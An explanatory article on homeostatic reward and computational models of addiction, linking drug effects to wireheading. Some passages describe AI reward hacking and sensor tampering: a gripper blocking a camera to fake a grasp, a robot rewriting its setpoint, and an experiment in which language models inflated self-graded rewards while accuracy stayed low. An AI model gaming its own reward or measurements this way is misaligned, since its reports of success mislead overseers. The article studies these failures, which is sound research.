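# Addiction and sensor tampering as failures of homeostatic reward

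## How homeostatic reward works and where it can be corrupted

Animals survive by keeping internal quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow bounds, a process called homeostasis. An agent that learns from homeostatic reward, such as a rat, a person or a robot with a battery, earns reward when an internal variable moves back towards its target level (the setpoint) and loses reward when the variable moves away. Neuroscientists use this idea to explain why food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a fed one, and some AI researchers build it into simulated agents and robots.

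For an agent to learn from a meal, the food has to change the body, a sensor has to register the change, something has to compare the reading with the setpoint, and the result has to reach the part of the brain or program that learns. An agent that interferes with one of these steps can collect reward while its body gets no better, or gets worse. Drugs of abuse let animals and people do this, and several models of addiction start from that observation. A machine might do it by sensor tampering, which means changing the reading of an internal variable without changing the variable. Sensor tampering is one kind of wireheading, the general name for gaining reward by acting on the machinery that measures or delivers it.

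### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to gather as much reward as it can in the long run. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn. In these models, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are one of the main sites of learning.

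To maximize reward in the long run, an agent needs a rule for comparing reward now with reward later. The usual rule is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. The value of a situation or an action is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from then on.

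An agent has to learn these values from its mistakes, which are measured by the reward prediction error. This error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, minus the value the agent had stored beforehand. Suppose a rat has never met a lever, so it assigns zero value to pressing one, and a press brings food worth 16. The error is +16, and a rat that corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error now values the press at 1.6. After a few dozen presses, the value is close to 16 and the error is close to zero, even though the food is still worth 16. If the food then fails to come, the error is about −16 and the value starts to fall. A light that reliably comes on before the food acquires value in the same way, because its arrival raises the reward the rat can expect.

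*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that in standard reinforcement learning the designer fixes the reward in advance. An animal has no designer to tell it that water is good and cold is bad, so the source of its reward still has to be explained.

### Drive and homeostatic reward

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed drive-reduction theory. In this theory, a need is a departure of the body from its best state, a drive turns the need into action, and animals repeat whatever reduces the drive. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, but several observations later counted against it. Animals prepare for disturbances that have not yet come, even when the preparation itself pushes the body away from its best state. Money motivates people, although it doesn't directly meet a bodily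 need. Food injected into a vein reduces the deficit without being rewarding.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, expressed Hull's idea mathematically and combined it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounts for preparation and money, because value spreads backwards from a meal to whatever predicts or secures it. To explain the results with injected food, they proposed that animals use a meal's taste to estimate its nutrition, so food they can't taste gives no reward.

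Their drive is a single number that grows with the distance of the internal variables from their setpoints:

D(H) = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m), with n > m > 1

Here H is the state of the body, h is the level of one internal variable, h* is its setpoint, and the sum runs over all the variables. Homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

reward = D before − D after

(The review by Yoshida and colleagues swaps the letters n and m; the formula is the same.)

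If stored food is the only internal variable, and n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square root of the deficit's fourth power, which is the deficit squared.

| Event | True deficit before | True deficit after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal of 2 units, hungry agent | 5 | 3 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| The same meal, slightly hungry agent | 2 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| The same meal at the setpoint | 0 | 2 units too much | 0 − 4 = −4 |
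| The sensor falsely reads "no deficit" | 5 | 5 | 25 − 0 = 25 |

The meal is identical in the first three rows, but its reward falls from 16 to −4. The agent stops being hungry once it has eaten enough, which is the most attractive feature of the scheme. Until its stores run down again, an agent that starts with a deficit of 5 can earn at most 25 from eating, however it divides its meals.

The same formula also produces other familiar behaviour. At a food deficit of 5, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 16, while a coin toss between nothing and 4 units gives 0 or 24, an average of 12, so the agent avoids the gamble. If the agent is also 5 units short of water, the reward for the 2-unit meal drops from 16 to about 8.8, because the unmet thirst now makes up much of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin connect these properties with experiments in which hungrier rats work harder for food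 and in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, for an agent that discounts the future, the behaviour that maximises the sum of this reward is the same behaviour that minimises the sum of drive over time. So an agent that seeks reward looks after its body as a side effect, provided it correctly estimates how its actions affect the body. They note that if this estimate is biased, the result no longer holds and pathological behaviour can follow.

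The proviso clearly fails in the last row of the table. One false reading earns the whole 25 at once, more than any single 2-unit meal could, without feeding the agent. If the reading then sticks at "no deficit", every later meal earns zero and the agent has no reason to eat. If the sensor still responds to meals but reads 5 units too high, a real meal registers as overeating and earns −4, so a starving agent learns to refuse food.

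It is harder to establish whether brains compute anything like this. Dopamine, a chemical messenger released by certain midbrain neurons, is the usual candidate for carrying the reward prediction error. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites these neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. This evidence is consistent with a reward that grows with the deficit, but also with many other rules.

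In a machine there is no such doubt, because the programmer writes the rule. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studies simulated agents that can share food. In one setting, each agent has an energy level that falls by 0.003 at every step and rises by 0.1 when the agent eats. The setpoint is zero, the drive is the squared distance from it, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent gets its energy level through interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, which in a machine means the readings of its internal sensors. In a simulation the reading and the true level can be the same number, but a physical robot has access only to the reading.

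### The rats behind the word "wireheading"

The best-known case of reward without any benefit to the body came from an accident. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist with little training in physiology, joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, where the graduate student Peter Milner taught him to implant electrodes in rats' brains. They were aiming at the midbrain reticular system, a region researchers linked with sleep. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), a comment by a former student of Olds, the first electrode Olds placed himself ended up far forward of its target. An X-ray showed the error, but the rat died before the tests were over, and nobody recovered its brain to find the exact spot.

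Olds let the rat wander and gave it brief pulses of current by hand. It kept returning to the place where it had last received one. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. The experimenters could steer the rat to a chosen corner within five minutes by giving it a pulse for each step toward that corner. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. It received current halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stopped there without going on to the food.

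For the published experiment, Milner built a box with a lever that rats could press to stimulate their own brains. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, compared how often the rats pressed with the current on and with it off. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* says each daily session had three hours with the current on, then thirty minutes with it off. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results for all 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the forebrain, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between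 the two halves of the brain, pressed in 6 per cent with the current on and 3 per cent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed with the current on but pressed in 21 to 31 per cent of intervals once it was off, as if the current were a punishment.

The contrast within each animal is hard to dismiss, even though the group had only four animals and the threshold of one press in half a minute was low. The first rat that Olds tested with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When he cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner judged this reward's control over behaviour to be extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

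An early objection was that the current might merely activate a feeding centre, so that the rat felt as though it were eating. Thompson recounts how Olds and two colleagues tested this in 1971 with much finer electrodes. Current made rats drink in some places and eat in others. In a fairly wide region it did neither, but rats would still work to receive it. The effects were mixed in a zone in between. The system that delivers reward is therefore at least partly separate from the systems that track particular needs, and a current can reach it without passing through any of them. Most sites that support self-stimulation lie along dopamine pathways, as *The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli* notes, and the behaviour persists only while dopamine rises.

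The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in 1969 for people with such an electrode. In his stories, the experimental rats press their levers until they die. The 1954 experiment could not have shown that, since its sessions lasted hours and the rats ate normally outside the box. Writers on AI later adopted the word. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces it back to Olds and Milner and uses it for agents that manipulate the measurement of reward and neglect the task the reward was meant to encourage.

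### Five places where the loop can be corrupted

A homeostatic reward can be corrupted at five points, listed here from the outside inwards: the outside world, the internal variable, the sensor or estimate, the setpoint, and the reward or learning signal. An electrode in the reward system acts on the last of these.

An agent can exploit its reward in the outside world by farming, which means repeating a rewarded event for the reward alone. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it brings in a lost shoe might start carrying shoes out to the garden, and a household robot that earns a point for each key it picks up might drop and pick up the same key all afternoon. Africa and Ting mention a real case, in which a game-playing program finds a bug that inflates its score. Farming is not wireheading, because every sensor works and every count is correct. A strict homeostatic reward gives some protection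 against farming. An agent that lets its deficit slip from 3 to 5 in order to enjoy the next meal loses 16 as the deficit grows and gains 16 when it returns to 3. With discounting, the agent ends up with a small net loss, because the loss comes before the gain. The protection disappears if a designer adds a bonus for the event itself, or rewards falls in drive without penalizing rises.

An agent can also bring the internal variable to its setpoint in a way that causes harm elsewhere. Alcohol lowers body temperature, so an overheated animal could in principle drink it to cool down, and its drive would really fall. Damage to its liver wouldn't reduce the reward unless liver function were also one of the variables used to calculate drive. Similarly, a robot that regulates only its battery charge would receive no penalty for using the fastest charger, even if that charger overheated its cells.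 Adding cell temperature to the regulated variables would fix that problem, but the reward would still ignore harm to anything those variables don't cover.

Bodies also learn to counteract a drug's effects. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature markedly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue then came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to heat themselves in advance to offset the cooling.

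Saccharin is the standard animal example of a corrupted sensor or estimate. It has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals pursue it because the taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their drive. A wrong estimate like this can produce more reward than a false reading of the body. The false reading in the table gave a reward of 25 once. If each sip tastes like 2 units of food and delivers none, the true deficit stays at 5 and every sip gives a reward of 16 until the animal corrects the estimate. Africa and Ting cite a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They class this as reward hacking, the broader category of exploits of a badly chosen reward, but it resembles sensor tampering in one respect, since the gripper changed the camera's image without moving the object. A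 homeostatic robot would do the equivalent by overwriting its own battery gauge.

Drive depends on the setpoint as much as on the variable, so an agent can reduce drive just as well by changing the setpoint. A robot with write access to its settings file could, at 10 per cent charge, make 10 per cent the new setpoint. Its drive would fall to zero, but its battery would be as low as before. In animals, the setpoint is more likely to move slowly and in the direction that increases drive. An allostatic shift is a gradual change of a setpoint under repeated disturbance, and Keramati and Gutkin suggested that a setpoint which adapts to experience could account for drug tolerance and so for addiction. A higher setpoint makes each dose more rewarding because the animal starts with a larger deficit. In the worked example, raising the setpoint by 2 units increases the deficit from 5 to 7 and the reward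 for a 2-unit meal from 16 to 24.

The rats at McGill show corruption of the reward or learning signal. The current reduces no deficit, so no signal in the loop stops the animal. Africa and Ting built a machine version by training two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on simple tasks such as one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside score. On summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 when its own grade was the reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

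A good part of that gap is ordinary overconfidence rather than wireheading. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on reward, compared with about 0.92 when it did. They also did not have to find the reward channel, because the experimenters gave it to them.

An experimenter who only watches an animal eat cannot tell a corrupted reward from a corrupted setpoint or a corrupted sensor. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food, rich in fat, sugar or salt, by adding a fixed bonus to its homeostatic reward. They show that when drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has exactly the same effect as a higher setpoint or a sensor that reads the body as emptier than it is. For example, a bonus of 4 on a 2-unit meal is equivalent to raising the setpoint by 1 unit. With either change, the meal earns 20 when the animal is 5 units below the original setpoint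 and zero when it is at that setpoint.

Changing the size of the meal helps a little in distinguishing a bonus from a higher setpoint. If the bonus stays at 4 however small the portion, a 1-unit meal at a deficit of 5 gives a reward of 13, whereas with the higher setpoint it gives 11. But changing the portion can't distinguish a change in the setpoint from a change in the sensor, because drive depends only on the difference between the two. That requires measuring the variable in the body and comparing it with the sensor's reading.

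## Models in which a drug corrupts the learning signal

Many drugs act chemically on the brain's learning signal. Cocaine blocks the reabsorption of dopamine, so more of it stays between neurons, while nicotine and heroin raise dopamine less directly. If dopamine carries the reward prediction error, a dose of cocaine affects learning as a better-than-expected outcome would, whatever the actual outcome. In 2004, the neuroscientist A. David Redish built a model of addiction on this one effect in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*.

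### An error that never reaches zero

Redish starts from the ordinary learning rule. For a move from an old situation to a new one, it is:

δ = γᵈ [R(new) + V(new)] − V(old)

V(old) ← V(old) + η δ

Here δ is the prediction error, R the reward on arrival, V the stored value, γ the discount factor, d the delay and η the learning rate (the fraction of the error that the agent corrects). Learning stops when δ reaches zero.

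Redish assumed that no learned value can cancel the dopamine that a drug releases chemically. An agent that takes a drug therefore learns from a different error:

δ = max{ γᵈ [R(new) + V(new)] − V(old) + D(new), D(new) }

D(new) is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes, not the drive D of the earlier formulas. The error is the ordinary error plus the surge, or the surge alone, whichever is larger. The error on taking the drug therefore never drops below the surge, however much the agent expected.

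This example assumes a learning rate of 0.1, no discounting, and nothing of value after the outcome. Food gives a reward of 1, and the drug gives the same reward plus a surge of 0.5. The table shows the value of the situation that leads to each.

| Visits | Food | Drug | Drug, if the equation had no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 1.49 |
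| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 50.48 | 1.50 |

For the first ten visits, the agent treats the drug like a food 1.5 times as good. After the eleventh, the drug's value exceeds 1 and the floor applies, so each further visit raises the value by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, without limit. With no floor, the extra dopamine produces only a fixed overestimate of 0.5, as the last column shows.

In Redish's simulations, the drug carried a reward of 1.0 and a surge of only 0.025, and agents chose between it and an alternative reward of varying size. They chose the drug more often after 750 to 1,000 actions than after 250 to 500, though they still chose the alternative when it was large enough. As the cost of each choice rose, drug choices fell about half as steeply as choices of natural rewards (slopes of −0.8 and −1.5). Ordinary reward explains the early drug taking and the accumulated surges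 explain the later drug taking, so casual use becomes something like compulsion even if the brain's sensitivity to the drug never changes.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value really grows forever, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. In a variant of the simulation, each dose cut the effect of all rewards and surges by 1 per cent. Behaviour was similar, but values stayed finite. In the worked example, the guaranteed additions of 0.05 would then total at most 5.

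These equations do not include the state of the body, so a starving agent and a fed one learn the same thing from the same dose. Any agent that learns from prediction errors can therefore fail this way if something can add to the error, whether or not its reward is homeostatic. This includes programs with no body. A later experiment put Redish's drug term into agents that play the video game Snake.

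A homeostatic reward would protect the agent from the surge only if the model had no floor. Suppose the drug pushes an internal variable past its setpoint and so earns a reward of −4, like the unneeded meal in the earlier example. The floor keeps the error on the first dose at +0.5, so the agent learns to want a drug that harms it. If the floor is removed, the drug's value settles at −3.5 and the agent learns to avoid it.

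### Blocking and the experiments that tested it

Blocking is an effect in animal learning that the psychologist Leon Kamin described in 1969. An animal first hears a tone before food until the tone fully predicts the food. The experimenter then turns on a light together with the tone and delivers the same food. The animal learns little or nothing about the light. In a prediction-error model, the tone already predicts the food's value of 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value.

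With a drug, the floor keeps the error at 0.5, so the light gains 0.05 at every pairing even though it is redundant. Redish therefore predicted that cocaine and other addictive drugs should not show blocking. This prediction also depends on the floor. Without the floor, the value of the tone settles at 1.5, the error goes to zero, and the tone blocks the light as it does with food. Blocking with a drug would therefore count against the floor, but not against the broader idea that drugs add to the learning signal.

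Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested the prediction in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine, using a procedure in which drug-related cues revive drug seeking, and found that cocaine did show blocking. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), Redish accepts that this went against the model and describes a second failure. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever should gain value because every dose brings a positive error, whereas it should lose value if rats simply learn what to expect. The results did not fit the model.

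Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine strengthens the short bursts of dopamine activity that seem to carry the prediction error. The pharmacological point is fair, but it raises a difficulty for Redish, who built the model on assumptions about cocaine.

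The researchers implanted catheters in 134 male rats and gave some food and the others nicotine. For ten days, some rats in each group received the reward together with a first cue, a light or a tone, 15 times a session. The rest received the cue and the reward at separate times. For four more days, every rat received the reward with a second cue, and the first cue also came on for the rats that had learned it. Afterwards, the rats could press a lever that produced only a cue. The score was the share of all lever presses that went to this lever, so 0.5 means the rats showed no preference for the cue.

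The rats rewarded with food showed blocking. The second cue scored 0.59 in rats that already had a predictor and 0.69 in rats that did not. For nicotine the scores were 0.57 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant. This does not establish that nicotine escapes blocking, because neither nicotine score differed reliably from 0.5. Even the rats with no earlier predictor had not clearly learned about the second cue, so there was little learning for the first cue to block. The test of whether blocking differed between food and nicotine was also not significant (p = 0.08).

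Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. These rats averaged 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not significant. The average for the eight strongest responders to food fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that blocking fails in a vulnerable minority, which would mean that Redish's prediction holds for the animals most relevant to addiction.

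The evidence for this is weak. With seven rats, a drop of 0.17 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which hardly shows that no drop occurred. The comparison also leaves out rats without an earlier predictor, so the second cue could have scored lower only because it was trained for four days instead of fourteen. Redish in 2021 described the high responders as rats that showed blocking for food but not for nicotine, but each rat in the experiment received only food or only nicotine.

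Redish's model does better on dopamine itself. As an animal learns that a cue predicts food, its dopamine response moves from the food to the cue. With cocaine, the model predicts two surges, one at the cue and another at the drug, however experienced the animal. Redish could already cite 2003 measurements by Phillips and colleagues, in which dopamine rose sharply in trained rats both at a sound-and-light signal and at the cocaine that followed it. In 2009 Aragona and colleagues also found both surges, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that receives much of this dopamine. The surge at the cue appeared in its core and the surge at the drug in its shell, which complicates matters for a model with a single error signal.

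### A reward threshold that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues (2009), in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, kept Redish's drug term and added a loss of sensitivity in the brain's reward system after long use. They used average-reward learning, in which an agent judges each reward against the average it is used to. In their model, long exposure to cocaine raises this baseline, so an outcome has to be better than before to produce a positive error.

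A simplified version shows how the change restores blocking. If we subtract a threshold from the error in the worked example, and raise that threshold gradually from 0 to 0.5 as doses accumulate, the lowest possible error after a dose falls from 0.5 to zero. The drug's value then stops rising, and a light added to a tone no longer gains value.

The threshold also applies to everything else the animal does. A new food worth 1 now produces a first error of 0.5, so the animal learns about it more slowly. The agent also becomes less willing to wait, because it subtracts the higher threshold at every step. Suppose a reward of 4 takes five steps longer to arrive than a reward of 2. At a threshold of 0.1, the wait reduces the larger reward's value to 3.5, and the agent still chooses it. At 0.5, the wait reduces that value to 1.5, and the agent takes the smaller reward. Dezfouli and colleagues explain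 increased impulsivity after long drug exposure in this way, and their model is also consistent with experiments in which animals seek a drug despite punishment.

Recordings after long cocaine use fit a weakened learning signal better than an inflated one. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes dopamine neurons in rats that had given themselves cocaine. The neurons fired less strongly, and with poorer timing, when an unexpected reward arrived. They also failed to pause when an expected reward did not come. In a learning model, that failure would keep old values from falling. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found a weakened response to unexpected rewards across the brain's reward system in people with chronic cocaine addiction. Neither result tests Redish's surge directly, because both concern ordinary learning after drug use rather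 than the moment of the dose.

Dezfouli and colleagues published their model two years after the cocaine experiment, so its agreement with the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The simplified version above, at least, can be tested more sharply, because it implies that blocking should be absent after a few doses and appear only once the threshold has caught up with the surge.

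In the 2021 review, Redish counts this as a homeostatic model because its baseline adapts to experience. But the agent compares reward with that baseline, not blood sugar, temperature or any other condition of the body, so the repair leaves it as indifferent to its own health as before.

### Plans and habits with different values

People with long-standing addictions often keep taking a drug that they rate as not worth it. This is hard to explain with a model that stores one value per action, because the same value should determine both how people rate the drug and whether they take it.

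Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives the agent several sets of values, one for each level of abstraction. Getting coffee is a single choice at the top level, a handful of choices in the middle (walk to the door, cross the street) and a long string of movements at the bottom. In 2013, Keramati and Gutkin proposed such a model of addiction. The agent learns the values at each level from those one level up, in line with the chain of dopamine connections from the lower front part of the striatum, which handles more abstract choices, to the upper part, which handles habits. A drug adds a fixed amount to the error at every level.

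A natural reward adds nothing to the error, so all levels come to agree on its value. A drug adds a fixed amount, so each level settles on a higher value than the level it learns from. Suppose the top level values food at 12 and a drug at 10, and the drug adds 3 to each error. The middle level then values the drug at 13 and the bottom level values it at 16, while all three levels value food at 12. The agent's plan therefore favours food, but its habits favour the drug. Because this model sets no minimum on the error, the values stop rising, and the result is a permanent conflict between plan and habit rather than the unlimited growth in Redish's model.

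The original version ignored delay. Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025) add discounting in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. One step at the top level covers several at the bottom, so a single discount factor shrinks values more at the lower levels, and the levels then assign different values even to food. To correct this, they use a different factor at each level. If each choice splits into two smaller ones at the level below, a factor of 0.9 at the top becomes its square root (about 0.95) in the middle and its fourth root (about 0.97) at the bottom. With this change, all three levels valued an immediate food reward of 10 at 9 and a delayed one at 8.1.

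Palod and colleagues then let agents choose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that was always followed by a punishment of 10. Steeper discounting increased drug seeking at every level, probably in large part because the punishment came after the drug. One step later, a punishment of 10 counts as 9 with a discount factor of 0.9 but only as 5 with a factor of 0.5. The result agrees with studies in which people dependent on drugs discount the future more steeply than others, but it doesn't show whether the steep discounting or the dependence comes first. Palod and colleagues set the discount factor in advance, whereas in Dezfouli's model the drug makes the agent impatient.

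### Context and a person's own reasons

Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, calls these learning models the most empirically supported in the field but badly incomplete. One of Manu's objections concerns their basic assumption. Mice that lack dopamine still come to prefer cocaine, so a surge of dopamine can't fully explain why animals come to prefer the drug.

Other objections to Redish's model come from observed behavior. Craving can grow during abstinence, but in the model's equations, without a dose there is no dopamine surge to raise the value of taking the drug. Many people recover without treatment. Others plan carefully to get a drug, or take it to cope with distress, to give the day a routine or to have company. Rats that can choose between a drug and contact with another rat consistently prefer the contact, even after long drug use. Manu concludes that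 addiction is often a biased but conscious choice made in bad circumstances, which a value assigned to an action cannot represent.

Redish's model already included some of this context. In it, the choice to take a drug depends on the available alternative, which Redish used to explain why vouchers given for staying off cocaine help some patients. The model implies that vouchers should work best early, before the drug's value has grown.

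Redish gave the more substantial reply in 2021, when he no longer treated the surge as a general explanation of addiction. The brain has several ways of making decisions, including planning and habit, and each can fail differently. A teenager who smokes because they wrongly believe it will impress others has made a planning error. Someone who robs a shop for drug money is also not acting from well-practised habit. On this view, addiction is a symptom with many possible causes. One of them is the runaway learning of the 2004 model, which is present in the minority of users who lose control.

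This answers Manu's charge that the models reduce addiction to a single malfunction, though it still explains little about why one person's circumstances make a drug attractive and another's don't. It also makes the 2004 model much harder to refute, because a defender can say that any rat that shows blocking belongs to the unaffected majority. A fair test would have to identify the vulnerable animals beforehand by some other measure. Some rats choose cocaine even when a good alternative is available, and the same rats will cross an electrified floor to get the drug. They may be a suitable group, but Redish notes that nobody knows whether they show blocking.

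## Models in which a drug shifts the regulated variable and its setpoint

In Redish's model, cocaine adds to a learning signal regardless of the body's state. An older line of theory starts with the body's response to the drug. When a drug moves an internal quantity away from its usual level, the brain counteracts the change, and after many doses this opposition can outlast the drug. This idea led to a model in which cocaine produces homeostatic reward by the same formula as food, but each dose also raises the setpoint slightly, so the next dose is more rewarding.

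### From opponent processes to a satiety threshold

Strong feelings are often followed by opposite ones. Solomon and Corbit (1974) collected examples in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, including one from dogs that received ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks the dogs' heart rate rose, in some cases by 150 beats a minute, and afterwards it often dipped 20 to 30 beats below normal for up to a minute. After several sessions the shocks barely raised their heart rate, but the dip afterwards could exceed 50 beats and last two to five minutes.

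Solomon and Corbit explained addiction with two processes. The a-process is the direct response to a stimulus and stays about the same with repetition. It triggers an opposing b-process, which starts and fades slowly and grows stronger with repetition. The resulting feeling is the a-process minus the b-process. Suppose an opiate produces an a-process of 10. For a new user with a b-process of 3, the drug feels like +7 and its absence like −3. Once the b-process has grown to 9, the drug feels like only +1 and its absence like −9, so the user now takes it mainly to end the bad feeling. A pleasure leads to this only if its b-process lasts. The b-process after a single sweet is short, and a dog given one stares at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then loses interest.

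In opponent-process theory, the neutral point is fixed, and a user who waits long enough after a dose returns to it. Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, argued that frequent users take each dose before the last b-process has faded, so the remainders add up and the user starts each dose from a lower point. They called the result an allostatic state, a lasting departure of a regulatory system from its normal level, with a new setpoint. They attributed it to weaker signalling by dopamine and the brain's own opioids, together with overactive stress systems. Part of their evidence comes from rats that work for electrical stimulation of the reward system. During withdrawal from cocaine, opiates, alcohol or nicotine, these rats need a stronger current before they will work for it, an effect that sometimes lasts up to a week. But Koob and Le Moal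 described these changes without equations, so their account can't predict how much of a drug an animal will take.

Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), in *Satiety threshold*, could predict this to within minutes, and they did it by leaving feelings out altogether. They assumed that a rat takes another dose of cocaine whenever the amount in its body falls to a fixed level, the satiety threshold. *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration* gives the resulting time between doses as:

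interval = half-life × ln(1 + dose / threshold) / ln 2

Tsibulsky and Norman estimated a threshold of about 1.7 mg of cocaine per kilogram of body weight and a half-life of 8.2 minutes. A dose of 1.7 mg/kg taken at the threshold doubles the level in the body, which then takes one half-life to fall back to the threshold. A dose twice as large lasts 13.0 minutes rather than 16.4, because the body clears more cocaine per minute when more is present. As a test, they infused cocaine continuously at the rate at which a rat clears it at the threshold, about 2 micrograms per kilogram per second. The rats took no cocaine themselves during the infusion. Tsibulsky and Norman concluded that this behaviour can be described without words like "craving" or "reinforcement".

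The equation doesn't explain why a rat should have such a threshold, or why it should ever rise. In 2005, Serge Ahmed and George Koob suggested a reason with a model in which the regulated variable is the responsiveness of the brain's reward system. In the model, this responsiveness starts out below its setpoint, cocaine raises it, and the animal takes cocaine to close the gap. Long-term use lowers the responsiveness and widens the gap, so the animal takes more cocaine and is more motivated to get it.

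### Cocaine as a homeostatic reward

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) kept the idea of a regulated variable but objected that these earlier models contain no learning. Such models can't explain how a rat learns to press a lever for cocaine, or why it relapses long after it has stopped. Ahmed helped develop the new model, which combines his earlier work with the theory of homeostatic reward that Keramati and Gutkin published in 2014.

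The model has an internal variable h, which probably corresponds to the effect of dopamine in the striatum. A dose of cocaine raises h quickly, and h then falls as the body clears the drug. The reward for a dose, as for food, is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Each dose also raises the setpoint h\* slightly, and time without cocaine slowly lowers it. Keramati and colleagues limit how far the setpoint can rise or fall, since no biological quantity can grow forever. In the simulations, the setpoint starts at its lower limit of 100 and can rise to at most 200.

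A simplified version is enough to show how the main results arise. It takes drive as the squared distance from the setpoint and lets each dose act at once:

h after t minutes = h × 2^(−t / half-life)

h after a dose = h + K

reward for a dose = (h\* − h)² − (h\* − h − K)² = K × (2 × shortfall − K)

K is the rise in h that one dose produces, and the shortfall is h\* − h just before the dose. The reward is positive only if the shortfall is more than K/2.

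Suppose the setpoint is 2, the dose is 0.5 and the half-life is 15 minutes. At the start of a session h is zero, so the shortfall is 2 and the first dose gives a reward of 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. If the agent takes more doses in quick succession, the next three give rewards of 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25, and a fifth would give −0.25. The agent therefore takes about four doses as quickly as it can and then stops. Rats start their sessions with a similar burst, called loading. In the full simulations, cocaine takes several seconds to reach its maximum effect, so an agent that can press the lever again almost immediately takes too much and then pauses for several minutes.

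After the burst, the agent waits until h has fallen to 1.75 and takes a dose that lifts it to 2.25. To keep h near the setpoint, it has to replace what the body clears, and the body clears a fixed fraction of whatever is there:

doses per hour = elimination rate × setpoint / dose

A half-life of 15 minutes gives an elimination rate of 0.693 / 0.25 = 2.77 per hour, so the agent needs 2.77 × 2 / 0.5, or about 11 doses an hour. If the setpoint rises to 4, it needs about 22.

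| Setpoint | Dose | Doses in the opening burst | Doses per hour afterwards | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | about 4 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | about 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | about 8 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1 | about 4 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

In the model, cocaine use escalates because the agent holds h at a higher level. The drug is no weaker and the body clears the same fraction of it, but at the higher level that fraction amounts to more cocaine.

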